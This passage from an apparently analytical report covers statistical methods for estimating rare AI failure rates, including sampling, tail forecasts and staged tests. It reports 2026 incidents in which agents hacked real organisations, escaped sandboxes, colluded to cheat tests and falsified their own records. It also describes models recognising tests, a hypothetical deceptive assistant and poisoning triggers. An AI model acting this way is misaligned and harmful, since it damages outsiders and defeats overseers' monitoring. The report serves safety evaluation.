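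1. Software checks the permissions in every run. It puts 10,000 runs in a high-risk group, because the agent could have changed a live system, and the rest in a low-risk group.
2. The developer replays 5,000 randomly chosen runs from each group with the new model.
3. Reviewers count the failures in each group and divide by the number of replays to get the group's failure rate.
4. The developer multiplies each rate by the group's share of the log and adds the results.

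| Group | Runs in the log | Share of the log | Replays | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Low-risk | 9,990,000 | 99.9% | 5,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The estimated failure rate is 0.001%, or one in 100,000 runs. Skipping the last step would give an estimate of 0.5%, from 50 failures in 10,000 replays. That is 500 times too high, because half of the replays came from a group that makes up 0.1% of the log.

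A simple random sample of 10,000 runs would include about ten high-risk ones and have a 90% chance of containing no failures. The developer would need to replay about five million runs to find 50 failures this way.

The gain is just as large if nothing goes wrong. With 5,000 clean replays from the high-risk group, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in that group is 0.06%. With the ten that a plain sample would include, it is 26%. (These are bounds on p, the harm rate per opportunity, only if the high-risk runs really are opportunities, so false flags do the same damage here as in a count.)

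The estimate is most uncertain for the low-risk group. Zero failures in 5,000 replays are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.06%, and since this group is nearly the whole log, the overall rate could be 60 times the estimate. More replays would lower that limit very slowly. The definition of an opportunity gives a better reason to think the low-risk rate is zero, because a run without the necessary access can't end in the harm. This argument depends on how well the filter finds opportunities. If it finds 90% of them, the estimate rises from 1 to about 1.1 in 100,000, provided the ones it misses are similar to the ones it finds. The size of the correction is unknown if the missed opportunities are of a different kind.

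### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a more flexible version of the same idea. Instead of sorting runs into a few groups, the evaluator can give every run its own chance of selection, for example in proportion to a risk score. Let f(x) be the probability of drawing item x in ordinary sampling, g(x) the probability of drawing it in the targeted sample, and h(x) be 1 if it ends in failure and 0 if not. After k draws, the estimated failure rate is

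(1/k) × Σ [f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

The ratio f/g is the item's weight. In the example, high-risk runs are 0.1% of the log but 50% of the replays, so each has a weight of 0.002. Low-risk runs have a weight of 99.9%/50%, or 1.998. The 50 failures therefore give an estimated failure rate of 50 × 0.002/10,000, which is again one in 100,000.

The weights can also make the estimate unreliable. If a single low-risk replay had failed, it would have added 1.998/10,000 to the estimate, raising it from one to about 21 in 100,000. Targeted sampling gives very precise estimates when the failures are where the evaluator expected them, but very erratic ones otherwise. Kish's formula doesn't capture this difference, because it gives an effective sample size of about 5,000 plain replays wherever the failures turn up.

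The formula is unbiased only if g(x) is above zero for every item that could fail. An evaluator who never samples from some part of the log is assuming that the failure rate in that part is zero.

### Many replies to one prompt

A log records only one reply to each prompt, but a model's replies are partly random, so a prompt that got a safe reply may get a harmful one if it is sent again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a given prompt.

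They first showed that a model can answer a request safely once but give a harmful reply if it answers the same request many times. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For the most cautious model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

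Sampling ten thousand replies per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it more likely to produce harmful replies, then sample from this altered model. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original model is then 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies sampled from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

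The method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, and generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling. But the check on the smallest estimates is rough, because the comparison used 10,000 replies, which at that rate contain only one harmful reply on average. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

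A result for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts. When another model reworded the requests without adversarial intent, the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B's probability of replying harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but it rose to 28% for one rewording.

Suppose an assessor has 1,000 logged opportunities and shows, by sampling replies, that the new model has a negligible chance of doing harm in any of them. This is better evidence than 1,000 single clean outcomes, which could have been luck. But by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on p is still about 0.3%, because up to that share of opportunities could be of a kind missing from the log, and the model might do the harm in every one of them. Sampling more replies to the logged prompts doesn't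 reduce the uncertainty about other prompts.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

To get below that bound, the evaluator has to assume something about how the unseen prompts relate to the seen ones. Anthropic's 2025 forecasting study assumes that the probabilities of a bad reply to the most dangerous prompts follow a smooth curve. It uses a small sample of prompts to estimate the highest such probability in a much larger set from the same source.

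In the study, a prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it draws out the behaviour. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests how the highest of these probabilities should grow with the number of prompts. If one prompt in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q, then −ln Q should fall by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. The researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest values in their sample and extend it to larger values of n.

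The next table does this with invented numbers. The first two rows are measurements from 1,000 prompts. −ln Q falls by a third from the first row to the second, and the forecast continues at that rate.

| One prompt in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
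| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The developer can predict that, out of 100,000 prompts, the prompt most likely to get a bad reply will get one about once in 60 tries, even though the developer has not seen any bad replies.

In the main tests, a Claude model wrote prompts asking for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save money, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword instead of harmful replies in general. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes in the tests of the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

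An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction can still show that a risk is serious. The study also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

The largest extrapolation in the tests was about a thousandfold. The researchers think the method could extend to deployments of billions of prompts, but nobody could check such a forecast in advance. They also assume that the prompts in the sample and the deployment come from the same distribution, so an agent that gains a new tool would need a new sample.

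### Reaching rare outputs in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability that a random prompt makes a model produce an extremely long or repetitive answer. Its method, RareTrap, doesn't need the model's weights, so it works on commercial models. It breaks one very rare event into several more common steps. To find long answers, the evaluator sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. The evaluator then makes small changes to those prompts to get new ones whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of those 100, and repeats the process.

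With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tenth of the prompts got answers longer than about 880 tokens. A tenth of those got answers longer than 1,700 tokens, and a tenth of those got answers longer than 8,100. About a third of that last group passed the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%, from 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one answer that long. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, passed the target on about 1.3% of prompts.

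These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model rambles in real use. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that a formula assembles from the vocabulary of a small helper model, so changing the helper changes the prompts. For one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extreme repetition was 5% with one helper and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models on a common set of prompts, not for estimating how common the behaviour is after release.

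Overlong answers are also an easy target because length comes in degrees, so the method can select answers of 8,000 tokens as a step towards answers of 20,000. Accidents may also come in degrees, since an agent that deletes a few files without checking is closer to deleting a database than an agent that always checks is. But a model that behaves perfectly until it has a real chance to escape may show no intermediate behaviour for the method to select.

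### Failures that no sample contains

All of these methods make it easier to find failures on prompts that somebody can supply, but they give no evidence about opportunities missing from those prompts, such as runs with a new tool that can open a dam's floodgates.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, illustrate how much a gap in the prompts can matter. They tested whether outsiders could predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of about three of the actual ones. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to continue a task in the background, as for the rest. WildChat consists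 mostly of short chats and contains very little of that work.

An evaluator can write the missing prompts by hand, and running the model on them would give evidence about p for those situations. But importance sampling also requires f(x), the frequency of each situation in ordinary use, which nobody knows for an invented situation. A failure on a handwritten prompt therefore shows that the model can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

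A failure that depends on a rare cue is even harder to estimate. Suppose poisoned training data has made a certain phrase trigger sabotage, and the phrase appears in one run in a billion. On any prompt without the phrase, the probability of sabotage might be zero, and the importance sampling used by Angell and colleagues would correctly estimate it as negligible. An extreme-value forecast would also miss the sabotage, because prompts with the phrase don't follow the curve fitted to the other prompts. Stratified sampling would help only if the evaluator happened to put runs with the phrase in the high-risk group.

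Researchers have seen this kind of failure in very small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating how often a random input makes a model output a particular token next. Earlier researchers had run more than four billion inputs to establish the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often found no inputs that triggered them and returned an estimate of zero. An estimate of zero is worse than a wide bound because a reader could easily mistake it for proof of safety.

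Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that searching for bad inputs may be the wrong approach for the most dangerous systems. It considers an AI engineering assistant that only pretends to be benign. The assistant avoids causing harm whenever it suspects a test, and it fails to recognise a test so rarely that even billions of samples might not include a single failure. Every search would then find nothing, as it would for a harmless assistant. The deceptive assistant would still have a higher true probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe takes a complicated series of actions that it would sometimes choose and that a harmless system would almost never take by chance.

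The organisation therefore wants to calculate the probability from the network's internal structure, without finding an input that triggers the failure. In its simplest example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling, but if they always occur together, it is one in 100. The calculation therefore requires understanding how the features are related, although a rough estimate might be enough to tell a deceptive system from a harmless one.

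This is still a research programme, and assessors can't use it yet. It needs an automatic detector of catastrophic actions, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet know how to build. In the experiments ARC describes, its methods had not beaten importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu tried a related approach, sampling a model's internal activations instead of its inputs. This mostly avoided the false zeros, but the estimates for some tokens were still far too low, and the largest model they tested had four layers.

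## Testing with staged opportunities, and what the 2026 test runs showed

When past traffic contains no opportunities of a particular kind, evaluators can stage one. For example, they might give an agent an administrator's password, access to what appears to be a hospital's only patient database, and good reason to think that nobody is watching. The database is actually a copy, and the evaluators record every action.

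Staging can raise n, the number of opportunities, from a handful to thousands. Suppose a log contains ten real opportunities, all clean, so that the 95% upper bound on p, the harm rate per opportunity, is 26%. If evaluators add 10,000 clean staged opportunities, the bound falls to 0.03%, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that each staged opportunity gives as much evidence about p as a real one.

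### What a staged opportunity is worth

Staged opportunities are less useful when they differ in kind from those expected in deployment. Ten thousand scenarios about databases, for example, give little evidence about behaviour involving power grids. The evaluator therefore has to weight the results by the expected mix of opportunities, as with opportunities found in a log.

Repeating scenarios also makes staged tests less informative. The 10,000 runs might consist of 100 scenarios, each run 100 times. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the runs amount to only 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. A new scenario therefore usually adds more evidence than another run of an old one.

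A strategic system may also pass up a staged chance to cause harm because success looks unlikely, but still take a chance with better odds in deployment.

With such a system, the biggest loss probably comes from recognition. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of staged opportunities as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but treats the rest as real. It then fails a staged opportunity with probability (1 − r)p, and its chance of a clean record over S of them is

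(1 − (1 − r)p)^S ≈ e^(−(1 − r)Sp).

(1 − r)S real opportunities would give nearly the same chance, so (1 − r)S is the effective sample size. If the system recognises 99 of every 100 tests, 10,000 staged opportunities count as 100 real ones.

### How often models recognise tests

Besides forecasting misbehaviour from replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can tell a test from real use. They collected its transcripts from ChatGPT conversations and from standard tests, including tests for scheming, coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, and ordinary coding and mathematics problems. They then gave each transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the transcript came from a test.

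This detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each test category as tests, as well as 5.38% of the real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

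Williams and colleagues also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In the two groups of alignment tests, which look for scheming and cheating, they found mentions that it might be in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real traffic. They found reasoning about how somebody would oversee or score the model, which they call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of test runs, compared with 0.12% of real traffic.

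The next table shows how much evidence 10,000 clean staged opportunities would provide if each of these measures gave the true recognition rate for a strategic system.

| Assumed recognition rate (r) | Basis | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No recognition | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 26.8% | Highest rate of mentioning a test | 7,320 | 0.04% |
| 76% | Highest rate of metagaming | 2,400 | 0.13% |
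| 98.9% | Lowest rate for the detector | 110 | 2.7% |
| 100% | Highest rate for the detector | 0 | No bound |

The first measure is probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The detector's rate may be too high, because the detector had the whole transcript and was asked directly whether it was a test, while a model in the middle of a task has neither advantage. But a strategic system would have a strong reason to check whether it was being tested whenever a tempting chance came up, so the last two rows seem the safer assumption for deliberate harm. Recognition matters much less for accidents, because a careless agent makes mistakes in tests too.

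The detector's figures do not apply to every test. For example, nobody had tried to disguise the mathematics problems, and a careful test designer can remove clues in the format.

### Clean results and failures

A clean result is less informative than a failure when the model may recognise the test and behave safely because of it. Suppose a model gets through 1,000 staged opportunities without causing harm, and the question is whether it is harmless or would cause harm in 1% of real opportunities. If a dangerous model would never recognise the tests, the clean record multiplies the odds that the model is harmless by about 23,000. If it would recognise 98.9% of them, the factor is about 1.1. If it would recognise all of them, the factor is exactly 1, however many tests are run.

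A failure is still evidence in all three cases. A system that never causes the harm would not cause it in a test either, so a single confirmed failure shows that the model is not such a system, whether or not it suspected a test.

The failure rate in tests is still a poor estimate of p. A model that thinks it is playing a game may do things it would refuse to do to real people, which would make the rate too high. If the model behaves better because it suspects a test, the rate will be too low. An evaluator who finds failures in 2% of staged opportunities has learned that the model can fail this way, and roughly how often it does so in these tests.

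### Making tests harder to recognise

Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies to old conversations, all three measures of recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. By the detector's measure, recognition was therefore at most about 14%, so 10,000 staged opportunities would still count as 8,600.

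However, replayed traffic contains very few opportunities to cause serious harm, because real traffic contains very few. An evaluator could add one to a real coding session, for instance by leaving a password to a production server in a file. The rest of the session would look authentic, but the password might arouse suspicion because real sessions rarely contain one.

A staged test of an agent also needs tools that respond convincingly. In their experiment with employees' coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had one model simulate the tools. A second model, the judge, saw a real and a simulated continuation of a session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses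 and read-only versions of network services. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might find differences that it missed.

Realistic tests could deter a strategic system as well as measure it. Suppose such a system meets 10,000 staged opportunities and 1,000 real ones, and attempts harm whenever it judges the chance to be real. If it is as good as the detector at telling tests from real traffic, it makes about 110 attempts in tests and 946 in reality. If staged opportunities look no more like tests than real traffic does, it makes about 9,460 attempts in tests and still 946 in reality. Ten of every eleven attempts, most likely including the first, then happen in tests, where they do no damage. A system that understood these odds might therefore not attempt harm.

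### Clean test sheets for tasks with several steps

Many serious harms would take an agent several steps, and testers often examine the steps separately. For each step, they set up a computer as it would be when that step begins, let the agent try the step a few times, and record how often it succeeds. If it never succeeds, how reassuring that is about a long series of attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

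*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) works through an example with four steps and ten failed attempts at each step. The record comes from 2024 tests of two early Gemini models on a task called "Implement paper". The aim is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing all four steps.

1. Suppose the agent passes each step with the same probability, s. All 40 attempts fail with probability (1 − s)⁴⁰. Setting this to 1/40 gives s ≈ 8.8%, the highest value that the record doesn't rule out.
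2. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. At any given starting point, the chance of that is s⁴, or about one in 16,600.
3. A series of 169 attempts has 166 points at which four successes in a row could begin. The total chance is therefore at most 166/16,600, or 1%.
4. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes will do. With s at 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

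The same sheet therefore supports the 1% limit for 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if every failure resets the agent's progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Equal probabilities are the worst case for steps 3 and 4, so the limits also hold if some steps are harder than others.

The gap grows as the series of steps gets longer. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, to show an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing four steps in a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed attempts under full reset and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

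These figures put an upper limit on the agent's ability to complete the task when it tries. They help to decide whether a run was an opportunity at all, but they give no information about p. A model that deliberately underperformed would also show no successes.

The calculation also assumes, without testing it, that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that this could be wrong if the prepared computer differs from the state an agent would reach by itself, if the agent improves as it goes, or if there is another route to the goal. They cite earlier work which found that such tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

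Multiplying the steps' chances of success can be just as misleading when the steps share a cause. Suppose both steps of a task depend on a leaked password that turns up in 1% of series. Every attempt in a series succeeds if the password turns up and fails if it doesn't, so each step has a 1% chance of success on a fresh try. An agent that keeps its progress has a 1% chance of completing both steps in two attempts, but multiplying the two chances would give 0.01%.

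Whether an agent's progress carries over after a failure depends on the deployment, and testers can misjudge this. In two of the 2026 incidents, agents that were supposed to work separately passed on information, so one agent's progress lasted beyond its own run.

### The AISI runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack by giving them challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

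In ten of the 122 runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but judged that several attempts came close to succeeding.

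The ten runs contained 19 separate actions, and AISI's figures allow a breakdown by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Upper bound 6.6% |

All of these intervals were calculated as if the runs were independent, but they weren't. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind. The intervals are therefore too narrow, and the comparison between models is weaker than it looks.

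The set-up also encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them not to use the internet against outsiders, and AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

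It is not yet clear whether the agents knew their targets were real. AISI calls the evidence mixed, so an assessor can't say how many of the ten runs involved deliberate harm and how many were closer to accidents.

### Breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts incidents across a much larger number of test runs. After OpenAI disclosed a breach in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

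Six in 141,006 is about four in 100,000, roughly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. Much of the difference may come from the denominator. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet, but the breaches happened where a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, Irregular, had left a connection open. If only 1,000 of the runs had such a connection, the rate among those would be 0.6%. Anthropic's post doesn't give how many runs did, so outsiders can't calculate a rate per opportunity.

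Four of the six runs also attacked the same organisation in the same test, so they are closer to one trial than to four.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They mostly believed it, which makes these breaches resemble accidents more than deliberate attacks. But the three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Scoring all six runs only as failures would hide this difference.

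The earliest breach dated from April, but Anthropic found the breaches only when it went looking in late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Until then, these runs would have counted as runs without a breach.

OpenAI's breach was larger and harder to express as a rate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents in a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The testers had not meant to offer the agents any opportunity to cause serious harm, but the runs count as opportunities because the agents obtained that access themselves. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

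According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 would be about 3.5% of the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, or 0.8% if it launched 90,000.

Neither percentage describes what an agent would do alone. Of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents shared credentials and techniques, so for a bound on p, the episode is closer to one failure than to 700. Anyone who had treated the agents as independent trials would have badly misjudged the chance of hundreds failing together.

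Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on its tests. So a mistaken belief about the setting cannot explain this incident, although it largely explains Anthropic's. Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Agents in ordinary use also get impossible tasks, such as a request for a file that no longer exists, but they rarely have the same freedom to look for another way.

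The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the automated scorer. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some part of the record, always on a small scale. Every bound in the earlier calculations depends on the log accurately recording what the system did. Where agents may be able to alter the log, the developer needs a second record that the agents can't reach, such as network traffic captured outside their environment.

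### Incidents without a denominator

Meta confirmed a similar breach in August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and the model exploited a security weakness in another company's service. Fortune (2026) also reports Meta's confirmation, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls Meta's statement very brief and vague.

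None of these three accounts gives the number of runs, so the incident shows that the model could do this but not how often it does. One breach in 100 runs would be a rate of 1%, while one in 100,000 would be 0.001%. The incident is also not fully independent of Anthropic's incidents, because both companies used the same testing firm.

The same limit applies to collections of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) had gathered 44 cases by June in which agents took steps that were clearly against their users' intentions. METR excluded tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. The cases came from several sources:

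| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

Nearly half of the cases come from Anthropic, but that may only be because it publishes more detail. METR also chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating. Dividing the 44 cases by any number of runs would therefore give a meaningless rate, and a rise to 88 next year might only reflect better reporting.

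The collection is more useful as a record of how agents misbehave. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. An evaluator could turn each case into a set of similar staged opportunities. METR noted that none of the agents had effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That was before the July attack, in which agents falsified parts of their transcripts.

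### Reading the 2026 rates

All the available rates from staged tests are far above any rate estimated from ordinary traffic. AISI's 8% is more than 500,000 times the upper bound on the rate of the most serious alerts from OpenAI's internal coding agents, which is roughly 0.15 per million runs.

| Set of runs | Runs or agents involved | Total | Rate | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
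| AISI | 10 | 122 | 8% | Internet access on, filters off, some faulty tasks |
| Anthropic | 6 | 141,006 | 4 in 100,000 | Unknown number with a live connection |
| OpenAI's agents | About 700 | Tens of thousands | Roughly 1% to 4% | One joint event |
| Meta's model | At least 1 | Not given | None | No denominator |

The tests were designed to create hacking opportunities in every run, while a typical coding session offers none. If opportunities are rare in ordinary use and agents take a noticeable fraction of them, we would expect a large gap between the two kinds of rate. The behaviours and models also differ, so the comparison does not mean that agents are half a million times as dangerous in tests.

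The test settings were unrepresentative in other ways too. The agents were told to hack something, which few customers ask for, and they ran without the filters applied to customers' agents. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, the same conduct would be much less likely to succeed in a public product. But testers can check the safeguards separately, and their effectiveness does not lower the rate at which the models attempt such things. The companies' claims are also less reassuring about internal use, where developers sometimes run models without the usual filters.

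An assessor can reasonably use the 8% as a rough warning about one kind of harm, unsanctioned action against outsiders by an agent with a hard hacking task and an open connection. Applying it to an agent that books appointments would repeat the mistake of assuming a rate holds for a different mix of traffic, and this time it would overstate the risk.

None of the incidents was a catastrophe. If all 122 runs had offered a chance to cause one, this would put a 95% upper bound of about 2.4% on how often such a chance leads to catastrophe. Probably few runs offered one, which would make the bound higher, and if none did, the runs put no bound on that rate.
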